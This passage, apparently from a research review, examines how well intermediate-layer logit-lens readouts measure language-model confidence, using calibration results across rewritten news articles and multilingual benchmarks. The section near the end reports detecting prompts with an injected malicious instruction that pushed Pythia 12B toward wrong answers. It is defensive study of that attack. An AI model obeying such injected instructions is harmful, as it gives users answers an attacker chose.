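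This is an inference from averages. Confidence could still have been slightly lower on wrong answers than on right ones, but the study reports no AUROC to test this. The results show that a threshold on confidence fails, but not that confidence has stopped ranking the answers. Entropy in the middle layers might also differ between right and wrong answers, but the top token there was often an ordinary word rather than an answer letter, so a link with the verdict would need separate evidence.

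The study also lacks a control task, which Singh and colleagues call the most important remaining experiment. Sensational rewrites may be unusual text that would lower the models' accuracy on any task. Asking the same models to name the topic of the rewritten articles would test this. If topic accuracy did not fall, the damage would be specific to judging truth. The rewritten articles also keep the labels of the originals. If a sensational version of a real story added invented details, it would still be labeled real, even though "fake" could be a reasonable verdict.

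The change of register may have done so little harm in the medical study because style seldom indicates the right answer to a medical question, though it helps show whether a news article is fake.

### Other languages

The best layer for reading confidence can depend on the language of the question. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2025) tested eight model families on two translated multiple-choice benchmarks, MMMLU (15 languages) and Belebele (122 languages). On MMMLU, Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.046 in English but averaged 0.231 in the other languages. It was usually underconfident in those languages, whereas Aya, which was built to be multilingual, was overconfident in all of them.

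At each layer, the team measured the probability that the logit lens gave to the model's final answer, and compared it with whether that answer was right. This method suits error detection better than that of Joshi and colleagues, who judged each layer by its own answer. In English, Llama's calibration improved with depth and was best at the last layer. In most other languages, it was best somewhat earlier, from about layer 24 of 32, and then got worse. The same pattern appeared in all eight families.

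The team chose layers on one set of labelled questions and tested them on another. For one method, called LACE, they chose a separate group of layers for each language and averaged their distributions. The results on MMMLU, averaged over languages, were:

| Source of confidence | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC | Aya ECE | Aya AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.224 | 0.641 | 0.244 | 0.683 |
| Last layer, recalibrated | 0.202 | 0.635 | 0.092 | 0.681 |
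| Best single layer | 0.143 | 0.714 | 0.176 | 0.667 |
| LACE | 0.060 | 0.729 | 0.114 | 0.684 |
| LACE, recalibrated | 0.031 | 0.691 | 0.035 | 0.671 |

For Llama, an intermediate layer improved both ranking and calibration. In the 70-billion-parameter version, AUROC was 0.652 at the last layer and 0.846 at the best single layer, an unusually large gain for an intermediate readout. For Aya, AUROC hardly changed, and recalibrating the last layer lowered ECE more than LACE did without recalibration.

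Part of LACE's advantage may come from treating languages separately rather than from using earlier layers. The recalibrated last layer uses one correction for all languages, which suits neither those where the model is underconfident nor those where it is overconfident. LACE corrects each language separately. Recalibrating the last layer separately for each language would make the comparison fairer.

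The answer format may also explain some of Llama's low confidence. Its average confidence in Japanese was 0.240. If the four answer letters had all the probability, the most probable one would have at least 0.25, so some probability must have gone to other tokens. An earlier layer might look better calibrated because it gives more probability to the letters, even if it contains no better evidence about the answer. Measuring the last layer's confidence among the four letters alone would test this.

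The choice of layers transferred only partly to new questions. When Zhou and colleagues chose layers on Belebele and used them on MMMLU, Llama's ECE fell from 0.222 to 0.156, compared with 0.060 for layers chosen on MMMLU. On questions without answer options, using a single layer chosen on separate examples reduced average ECE from 0.355 to 0.242 for mathematics problems but barely changed it for factual questions, from 0.244 to 0.242. In English, ECE rose on both types of question. Layers therefore have to be fitted to data, much like a threshold, even when the score needs no training.

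### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Lens trajectories can also flag unusual inputs. Belrose and colleagues used them to detect prompts with an injected malicious instruction and reached an AUROC of about 1 on five of nine tasks.

A model can still answer an unusual input correctly. The injected instruction to print a particular wrong option lowered Pythia 12B's accuracy on SciQ, a dataset of science questions, from 95.5 to 62.6 percent. Even a detector that flagged every altered prompt and no others would therefore be flagging a correct answer about 63 percent of the time.

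Normal inputs can also lead to wrong answers. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model got every altered prompt wrong, but also 33 percent of the normal ones. An outlier detector learns what normal prompts look like, whether or not the model answers them correctly, so it is not trained to flag those errors.

Detecting unusual inputs is more useful for deciding when to check the error detector. If many new inputs look unlike the calibration set, the detector's threshold and weights may no longer be valid, and testing them requires new labelled answers.
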